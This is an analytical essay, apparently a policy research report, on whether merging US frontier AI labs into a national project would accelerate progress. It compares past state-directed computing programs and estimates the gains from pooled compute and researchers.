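Levin still defended the decision decades later. He writes that copying immediately gave the Soviet Union high-quality software and made possible a wide range of uses that its own designs could not yet support. The software was a big improvement. From 1973 the larger ES computers came with an operating system that could run up to 15 tasks at the same time, and with tools for programming in Fortran, Cobol and other common languages. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had put billions of dollars and tens of thousands of years of work into the System/360 software that the bloc could obtain.

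"At once" is an exaggeration. Western experts told the CIA that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Programmers had to find numerous small differences between the two kinds of hardware, and many found the work dull. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary. Customers also adapted fewer of IBM's application programs than planners had hoped, partly because most computers lacked enough memory.

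Even so, a Soviet architecture would have needed its own operating system and years of work on applications that already existed for IBM's. The Ural family gives little reason to think that this would have been faster than copying IBM. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both led the program and have an interest in defending it, but their case on software is convincing. A license from ICL might have worked better than either approach, since it would have come with people who knew how to build the machines.

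The decision to copy IBM was hard to reverse. By late 1969, opponents of a switch to ICL could argue that it would waste two years of documents and agreements. By 1980, the bloc had invested so much money and training in ES computers that the CIA expected them to dominate the bloc's general-purpose computing past the middle of the decade. The state kept some alternatives, including separate military computers and a line of large scientific machines called Elbrus. But to Goodman, the Elbrus-1 also seemed to follow an American design, from Burroughs.

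A national AI project could get stuck in a similar way if it merged the frontier developers and put nearly all their chips and researchers behind one method. If OpenAI chooses a poor method now, Google and Anthropic can continue with something else. IBM also took a huge risk on a single family of computers, but its customers could have gone to its competitors if the System/360 had failed. Government projects can also support several methods at once. Groves paid for several ways to make bomb fuel, and Warp Speed backed three vaccine technologies. The managers of an AI project would have to set aside compute for rival methods, and keep doing so even when the favored one seemed to be winning.

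The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union was following IBM, so it could see that the System/360 worked before choosing it. An American project at the frontier would have no such proof that a method worked, so committing early to one would be riskier. But it would start with staff and suppliers from competing companies, which the Soviet Union never had. The state-directed programs in Japan, the United States and China are closer comparisons in that respect, because private companies took part in them.

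## How have other state-directed computing and AI programs fared?

### Japan's chip project

Very large scale integration (VLSI) packs a huge number of transistors, the switches that do a computer's work, onto one chip. In 1975 Japanese politicians heard rumors that IBM would use such chips in a new family of computers, the "future system", by 1980 at the latest. IBM had abandoned the project that year, but the rumors led the ruling Liberal Democratic Party to demand a joint response. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) uses interviews and internal records to describe what followed.

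The project ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost 70 billion yen, or about $288 million. The government lent 30 billion yen of this without interest. The five participants, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, competed fiercely with each other and opposed the plan. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had sorted Japan's computer makers into pairs in 1971, but even the partners had hardly cooperated. The companies joined the project because they would otherwise have lost the subsidy, then argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory.

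The laboratory had about 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies. Its manager, a government engineer named Yasuo Tarui, chose them himself. They worked on tools and methods that every chipmaker needed, such as machines that draw circuit patterns with an electron beam. The companies developed applications in separate laboratories and kept competing for customers.

By 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines a micrometer wide or less, and the project had applied for more than 1,000 patents. Foreign equipment fell from 70–80% of the Japanese market for chipmaking machinery to about 50%. Tarui believed that Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology. He was judging his own work, but the fall in foreign equipment's market share is consistent with his view.

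Sakakibara gives most of the credit to the shared laboratory, where researchers from rival companies worked side by side. He also thinks it helped that everyone knew the target and the deadline, and that many promising ideas were ready for testing. Money mattered too, because the project's annual spending was two or three times what the five companies could have put into chip research themselves. However, the chairman of Texas Instruments remarked that his company spent as much on its own. The project therefore brought Japanese spending closer to American levels, and a US government project could not repeat that gain for AI companies that already lead the world.

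Other governments and companies tried to copy this success. *Competition and Cooperation* (2015) reports that the American chip consortium SEMATECH used the VLSI project as its model. Japan started a series of consortia when its chip industry slumped in the 1990s, according to Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (2009). Two of them, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building but learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences, and ended up doing almost the same research. Fujimura's explanation is that the VLSI researchers could concentrate on equipment, but by the 2000s the choice of material and the design of the transistor depended on each other, so chipmakers could no longer divide the work so neatly.

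### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 MITI began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers for artificial intelligence. According to Sakakibara, MITI modeled the project's organization on that of the VLSI project, again using researchers from rival companies. But MITI's goal was now original research rather than catching up.

The researchers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, a program with the right rule can deduce that Ann is Carl's grandmother. They designed special computers in which many processors would make such deductions at the same time. The goal was between 100 million and 1 billion deductions per second, compared with about 100,000 on an ordinary workstation of the early 1980s.

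The project spent more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million, and built several working prototypes, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers had improved enough to do the same work more cheaply, and they also ran customers' other software. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they are about 100 times as fast after ten years, so a specialized machine that takes that long to develop needs a very large initial advantage to still be worth buying.

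The Fifth Generation did train researchers and strengthen Japanese computer science, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during those years, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). The two Japanese projects are useful to compare because MITI ran both in much the same way. The clearest difference is that the Fifth Generation pursued a type of computer that only its designers were sure anyone needed, while the other project pursued a type of chip that the whole industry expected.

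### Strategic Computing

Fear of the Fifth Generation helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money from Congress for an American program. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research to pursue machine intelligence. It later commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the program's history but then withdrew its support. They never got full access to DARPA's records, but they were free to reach their own conclusions.

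DARPA planned the Strategic Computing program in layers. Better chips would make new kinds of computers possible, and those would run more capable AI software. The top layer was three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and software for planning battles. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop the lower layers and see what they made possible. His director, Robert Cooper, needed products and dates he could sell to Congress. The plan included both approaches without settling which took priority.

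The layers depended on one another, and this made the plan much riskier than it looked. Suppose that each of three layers has an even chance of being ready on time. If the product needs all of them, its chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Groves had faced the opposite situation with his three ways of making bomb fuel, since he needed only one of them to work.

DARPA never achieved machine intelligence. The biggest disappointments were computer vision and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA canceled the vehicle, which depended on vision. It also canceled the pilot's assistant, though that project had produced some useful parts. The program's layers also failed to connect. When Carnegie Mellon University later put a self-driving vehicle on the road, it used a laptop unrelated to the program.

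Other parts of the program did well. By the autumn of 1989, a speech recognition system called Sphinx could understand a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. DARPA's money also helped Intel and a startup called Thinking Machines build record-breaking computers that used many processors at once, though Thinking Machines later had to stop making hardware. In 1990 the Army used planning software called DART to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Its admirers say DART alone justified everything the program had spent on AI, though this is hard to check.

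Management was poor. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom they had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. The budget was cut in 1986 and 1987, and one office director cut the AI work, which his successor restored.

But Roland and Shiman doubt that better managers could have saved the plan. Apollo's engineers had most of the parts they needed or knew how to make them, whereas DARPA was trying to schedule inventions. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, also suggests that many of the goals were premature. Neural networks, the approach behind today's frontier models, attracted some interest within the program in the late 1980s, but that interest faded. If the US government had merged the whole field around expert systems in 1983, it would have backed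 the wrong method.

### China's pressure to use domestic chips

China is the closest current case, because its AI companies compete with one another while the government tries to steer them. The best-documented example is the government's pressure on developers to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers instead of Nvidia.

Several news reports link this policy to delays at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and that technical problems in training then delayed its next model. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had tried Chinese chips, found the results too weak and gone back to Nvidia chips for some of the training (summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*). Some of those Nvidia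 chips had allegedly been smuggled. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 model in April 2026. Bloomberg reported that the release was late because DeepSeek had spent months rewriting its software to run well on Huawei's chips, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary that does not identify the source of the information. DeepSeek said only that V4 could use Huawei chips for inference (running a finished model). Two unnamed people in the chip industry said DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. In February, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 inside China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, apparently in breach of American export controls (Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model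 under its hat*, 2026).

According to these reports, Huawei's chips were not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's in training. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many months Beijing's pressure delayed DeepSeek. DeepSeek has its own reasons to prepare for Chinese chips, since Washington could cut off its supply of American ones at any time. Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4.

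Huawei has made some progress since. In June the Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Huawei chips to refine a very large DeepSeek model after its main training, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The main training is harder, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, two unnamed people said in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huawei has said it will need another year after that to match what Nvidia was selling in the spring of 2026. The policy may therefore slow Chinese developers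 now and protect them later.

### Travel limits and idle data centers in China

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. This may stop some secrets and staff from leaving, but it also cuts researchers off from foreign colleagues. Similar isolation hurt Soviet computer designers, though nobody has measured the effect on China's progress.

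Local governments and state companies in China helped pay for a boom in data centers after 2022. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese news outlets reporting that up to 80% of the new computing power was unused. Many of the centers were in remote regions with cheap electricity, too far from big cities to answer users' requests quickly. The early figures show that a state can build computing power faster than it finds a use for it, though demand for AI has grown since then and more of this capacity may now be in use.

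In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Seven months corresponds to about 8 points on Epoch's index at the recent trend. Justin Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He and other researchers there blamed a lack of good hardware. That shortage comes partly from American export controls and partly from Beijing's own limits on imports, so the 7-month gap doesn't measure the effect of state direction alone.

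### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and its supporters compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order required the Energy Department to build a platform combining federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI, and to demonstrate it by mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

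The department roughly met that deadline. At a summit in July, after several delays, officials showed a recorded video of the platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that scientists can use the platform to choose a frontier model and start work without going through procurement themselves. The Pentagon got early access to Claude through the same kind of approved middleman. At the same event, the department announced awards to 278 research teams. The largest was for a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster. By October the total had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's announcements included $159 million for more advanced projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing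 initiatives* (2026).

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, and Senate appropriators proposed at most $467.8 million for work related to Genesis, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says that a lack of money is limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is taking research funds from elsewhere to pay for it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

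Genesis does not appear to build frontier models. It gets them from partners that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The national laboratories are developing AI for particular jobs, such as materials design and classified nuclear work, and Oak Ridge is getting two new computing systems (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Gil complains that people pay too much attention to the AI and too little to the science. Genesis could make the government a better customer for frontier AI, but it gives officials no control over what the developers build next.

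### Known paths and competing firms

The table sorts these programs and the Soviet copies of IBM's computers by whether the technical path was known at the start and whether companies still competed.

| Program | Path known? | Companies competed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's VLSI project | Yes | Yes | Nearly caught up with IBM |
| Later Japanese chip consortia | Partly | Yes | Mostly disappointing |
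| Soviet copies of IBM computers | Yes | No | Stayed behind |
| Fifth Generation | No | Only outside the project | Prototypes that few wanted |
| Strategic Computing | No | Yes | Useful parts, no machine intelligence |
| China's move to domestic chips | Mostly | Yes | Good for running models, weak for training |
| Genesis Mission | Mostly | Yes | Too early to judge |

The only clear success had both a known path and competing companies. The path for frontier AI is only partly known. Developers know that more compute and better training data improve their models, but they don't know which methods will lead to AGI.

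One success among seven programs is very thin evidence. Two are still running, and hindsight affects which programs are labeled successes or failures, as it did for the crash programs. The VLSI project was also trying to catch up, which is usually easier than staying ahead. Above all, nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the state, so none of these results can be compared with the pace of private development.

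## How much faster would the merged labs' computing power make progress?

If the US government merged the frontier developers, the quickest change would be in compute. One project would control the chips that competing companies now use separately, and it could pool them without waiting for new data centers.

### How the companies divide their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence ranges.

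| Developer | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of these chips. They rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also rent to other customers. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI laboratories use. The rest goes to cloud customers and the systems that choose ads and posts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

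OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on running models for customers and half on research and development (R&D). Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that part at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

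### Epoch's estimate for a national project

Epoch AI had earlier found that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, argued that a US national project could complete a run of that size by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

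They began with the budget. At its peak in the 1960s NASA received about 0.8% of GDP, which was equal to $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed three years of spending at this level, with 80% going to hardware. An H100 can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they expected that number to rise by 30% a year. The training run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips achieving 40% of their top speed. They then doubled the result, because developers can train with less precise numbers that the chips process twice as fast:

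0.8 × 244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho also estimated the compute from Nvidia's sales. If American purchases stayed on trend, the project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they calculated could do 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At 40% of an H100's top speed, the total is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, still near their headline figure.

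The two methods roughly agree because the government's budget would buy about as much hardware as the companies were going to buy anyway, so very little of the two-year gain comes from extra money. If compute grows fourfold each year, two years of growth is a factor of 16. Berg and Ho attribute a factor of four or five, or about one year, to putting the companies' compute under one organization. Most of the remaining factor of three or four must come from using a much larger share of the chips for a single training run, which leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

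Private companies have since overtaken the hardware part of this scenario. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest American owners of AI chips held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. If their stock triples in 2026, as the world's did in 2025, they will have passed 27 million around August, more than a year before Berg and Ho's project would. Some of those chips are outside the United States, but a national project on NASA's old budget would no longer stand out for its size.

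Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), after multiplying the chips' power by 0.4 because the chips would achieve only 40% of their top speed. But a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, and Epoch's earlier work counted the full peak demand of every chip. Without the 0.4 multiplier, the estimate rises to 18.5 GW.

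OpenAI's numbers support the higher estimate. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 GW for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 GW. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips are more efficient, at about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (calculated from figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), which would reduce the total to 22 GW. Berg and Ho thought the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants due in 2027 could power the whole run at one site, but a run that needs around 20 GW would have to be spread over many sites. The power requirement matters less for a merger of existing developers, because their chips already have electricity.

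### The merger with newer figures

Epoch's 2026 estimates make it possible to redo the consolidation step. The sum below is simple arithmetic on Epoch's central estimates, and Epoch has not published it as a forecast:

- total for the five developers: 1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615 = 6.127 million
- compared with OpenAI alone: 6.127 ÷ 1.743 ≈ 3.5 times
- time OpenAI would need to grow that much at fourfold a year: log 3.5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.9 years, or 11 months

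The growth rate is based on OpenAI's compute, which roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch's rougher estimates from May 2026 put the labs' combined compute at about 3.7 times OpenAI's, which also comes to 11 months of growth at that rate.

The confidence ranges are wide, but they don't change the answer much. If OpenAI is at the top of its range and the other four are at the bottom, the merger multiplies its compute by only 2.4 and saves seven to eight months. Five developers can't have more than five times the compute of the largest one, so the saving can't exceed 14 months. The data are also a year old, and Anthropic has probably caught up somewhat since then, which would make the gain a little larger.

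A government could also take the chips that the laboratories don't use. The five biggest American owners have 14 million H100-equivalents in total, which would be about eight times OpenAI's share, or 18 months of growth. But taking them would be a much bigger step than merging the laboratories, because those chips also run Facebook's and Instagram's feeds and the AI systems of thousands of other companies.

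### A gain that happens once

Merging the developers multiplies compute by 3.5, but only once. After that, the project's compute grows only as fast as it can get new chips. If it still grows fourfold a year, the project stays 11 months ahead of where OpenAI would have been.

The gap could even shrink. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025, because they have been taking a larger share of it. The merged project would start with more than a third of the world's AI compute, so it would have less room to increase its share. The table shows what would happen if OpenAI's compute would have kept growing fourfold a year without the merger, but the project's grows only threefold. Amounts are measured relative to OpenAI's compute at the time of the merger, which is set to 1.

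| Years after merger | OpenAI alone | Merged project | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 95 | 3 |
| 4 | 256 | 284 | 1 |

This is a pessimistic case, since the project could keep growing quickly for a while by outbidding other users. But the companies are already consolidating without the government. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Each deal like this brings private progress closer to the pace a merger would achieve.

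A higher growth rate would be worth much more than a one-time gain. A project that grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold would gain about two months every year. To grow that fast, it would need more chips from the factories each year or better methods. More compute for experiments could help improve the methods, but only if the project also has enough researchers with ideas to test.

### From compute to capability

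Eleven months of compute growth is not the same as 11 months of AI progress. Over those months the companies would also have improved their methods, and a merger doesn't deliver next year's methods today. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, and the merger's factor of 3.5 is worth

12 months × log 3.5 ÷ log 12 ≈ 6 months

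The threefold figure is only an assumption. If methods are improving faster than that, the extra chips are worth less time.

The project could not immediately use all of its compute in one training run. Developers first test their methods in smaller "derisking runs", because a mistake in a very large run wastes months. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that such experiments are essential before a long and expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Berg and Ho make the same point about their own estimate, and suggest it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to competition, because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time. So developers with spare chips don't always use them for a bigger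 run, and the extra compute would probably help a merged project's experiments first.

The merged labs would also have several kinds of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and most of Google's compute is in chips of its own design. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia's. Together, those three had about 3.35 million H100-equivalents, or 1.9 times OpenAI's share, an increase equal to less than six months of compute growth. The project could move customers onto the Google and Amazon chips and keep Nvidia's for training. But OpenAI's models would need new software to run on Google's and Amazon's chips, and DeepSeek reportedly spent months on similar work for Huawei's.

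### Turning off the products

The project could free more chips if it stopped serving customers. At OpenAI, where customers use about half the compute, this would double the amount available for research, a gain equal to another six months of compute growth. Anthropic would gain less, because most of its compute spending in 2025 already went to research and training.

Closing the labs' products would cut off about a billion OpenAI users and the many businesses that now depend on Anthropic's models to write software. It would also end the revenue that pays for the chips. Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year in early 2026, up from $9 billion three months before. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly spending $6 billion a quarter by the spring. The government would have to cover both bills, about $74 billion a year at those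 rates, before it bought any new chips.

A national project would therefore probably keep most of the products running. It might limit the heaviest users for a few weeks during a large training run, which would cost far less than shutting the products down.

### What a state budget could still add

Private spending on AI is now much larger, relative to the economy, than spending on either the bomb or Apollo was. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). An investment firm's estimate in Fortune put $646 billion at about 2% of US GDP, so the newer total is about 2.3%.

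| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, 1960s peak | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | 2.3% |

Not all of the four companies' money goes to AI, and some of it goes abroad. But Epoch expected worldwide AI investment alone to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP.

An Apollo-sized budget would now be about $130 billion a year, which would raise the four companies' spending by 18%. If compute rose by the same proportion, the gain would be less than two months. The gain would be larger if the government spent all of the money on frontier AI, since frontier developers use less than half of the compute that the industry buys. Even then, it would be about three months.

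These estimates assume that the government could find extra chips to buy. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, a sign that demand was already ahead of supply. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers need about two years to significantly upgrade a factory and four to five years to build an advanced one. Until that new capacity is ready, much of a new government budget would raise prices or take chips away from other buyers. A merged project might at least stop the developers from bidding against one another.

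Private money does have limits. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent more on capital investments ($556.9 billion) than their businesses generated in cash ($542.9 billion), for the first time in records going back to 2011 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Investors noticed the spending, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their autumn results (Financial Times figures, summarized in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*).

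So far the companies have been able to borrow what they need. An August study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Bank of America expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to reach up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Government money could matter more later in the decade. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's AI compute, they can add more only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. If investment were perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $2 trillion in 2028, or about 6% of today's US GDP. Private investors might refuse to pay that much.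 But a government that replaced them would need a budget about fifteen times as large as Apollo's, relative to the economy, and would have to double it the following year.

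## Would merging the labs' researchers and data speed up discovery?

The merged project's extra chips would be more useful if its researchers also found better methods to run on them. In principle, a merged team could find those methods faster. Frontier developers keep their best methods secret, so each uses compute on experiments that a rival has already run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Google released a reasoning model by December, DeepSeek by January and Anthropic by February. Each had to work out for itself much of the method, which its researchers could have learned from colleagues in a merged team.

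Failed experiments probably waste even more, because they leave no product for rivals to study. If one lab spends a month learning that a promising change stops working in large models, the next lab can spend another month learning the same thing. In *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, Denicolo and Polo show in a theoretical model that a merger can increase innovation by preventing this duplication, especially when the firms' projects are highly correlated. Frontier developers' projects very likely are, since the developers train similar models for similar customers.

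Pooling the labs' data would probably add less than pooling their researchers. The labs have all trained on much the same public web text. They differ in their private data, such as Google's YouTube videos, OpenAI's conversation records and each lab's own practice tasks. The practice tasks would be easy to share, but customer records would be harder because the labs have promised many business customers not to train on their data.

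### How much a bigger team helps

Economists often describe research with a simple function:

pace of discovery = c × (number of researchers)^λ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra people help. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Two teams that invent the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm, whereas two factories that make the same car produce twice as many cars as one. Trammell (2026) makes this point about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

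Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. Some forecasters use values between 0.4 and 0.55 but admit they have little evidence. A value of 0.4 implies that 1,000 researchers achieve only 16 times as much as one researcher, which is hard to believe, but also that they achieve 2.5 times as much as 100 researchers, which sounds reasonable. So λ may be lower for large teams than for small ones.

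Suppose that three labs have equally large and equally good teams, and set the pace of one lab working in complete isolation to 1. The merged team's pace would be:

- with λ = 0.8: 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4
- with λ = 0.4: 3^0.4 ≈ 1.55

These figures exaggerate the gain because the labs are not isolated. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. If each lab already gets half the benefit of a merger, its pace without one is 1.7 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, halfway between 1 and the merged pace. The table shows how many times faster the merged team would be.

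| Share of the benefit each lab already gets | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| All | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) |

The labs caught up with o1 within about five months, so the top row is too optimistic.

The speedup would also fade, because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances and a faster team uses up the easy ones sooner. A merger would increase research effort only once, as it would compute. In the standard growth models, a one-time increase in researchers raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how quickly the number of researchers keeps rising.

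### Fewer independent bets

The research function leaves out the choice of what to work on. Suppose that a neglected method is the right one, and that each of three labs has a 20% chance of backing it. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 49%

Under a single management with the same judgment, it is 20%. Once one lab has proved the method, the others can copy it.

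Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, in 2017. OpenAI bet much more heavily than Google did on making transformers bigger and training them to produce text, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 forced Google to change its priorities. A single project run by Google's managers might have taken years longer to make that bet.

Real labs hire from the same pool and watch the same results, so their choices aren't independent and 49% is too high. A merged project could also fund competing teams, as Groves did for bomb fuel. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, expects some racing between teams even inside one project. But it also says bureaucracy and reduced innovation might outweigh the gain from pooled compute, and doesn't settle which effect would be larger. Competition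 inside one project is fragile because a single manager can close a team to free up its chips, which OpenAI's leaders cannot do to Anthropic.

### What happened after mergers and breakups

No government has merged competing AI labs, and the best evidence on research mergers comes from drug companies. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merging European drug companies with similar companies that did not merge. Patenting and research spending fell substantially in both the merged companies and their rivals. The rivals' fell by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official, pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*. *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) found that drug mergers led to improvements in labeling and manufacturing but not to more approvals of new drugs.

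A merged drug company can raise its profits by dropping one of two competing projects, and a government in a hurry has no such motive. It would still have to combine teams that had not chosen to work together. Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital*, measured how much damage that does. They followed thousands of inventors through more than 500 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015:

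- The chance that an inventor stopped patenting altogether rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, and the most productive inventors lost their usual advantage in staying active.
- Inventors at the acquired companies became 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another firm, where they produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years.
- Those who stayed produced about 11% fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere.

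Some who stayed began working with colleagues from the acquiring company, and their output fell less and recovered. But they were already more productive, so the collaboration may not explain the difference.

These losses are big enough to matter in the three-lab example. In the middle of each range, 12% of the researchers give up research and 15.5% go elsewhere, which leaves 72.5%. If the remaining staff also produce 11% less, the merged pace is

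- with λ = 0.8: (3 × 0.725)^0.8 × 0.89 ≈ 1.66, compared with a private pace of 1.7
- with λ = 0.4: (3 × 0.725)^0.4 × 0.89 ≈ 1.21, compared with a private pace of 1.28

The merger would leave research 3–5% slower if the labs already get half the benefit of sharing, but 66% or 21% faster if they were completely isolated. Drug research differs from AI research in many ways, and patents are a crude measure of progress in either. Even so, the ordinary disruption of a merger could plausibly cancel the gain from sharing.

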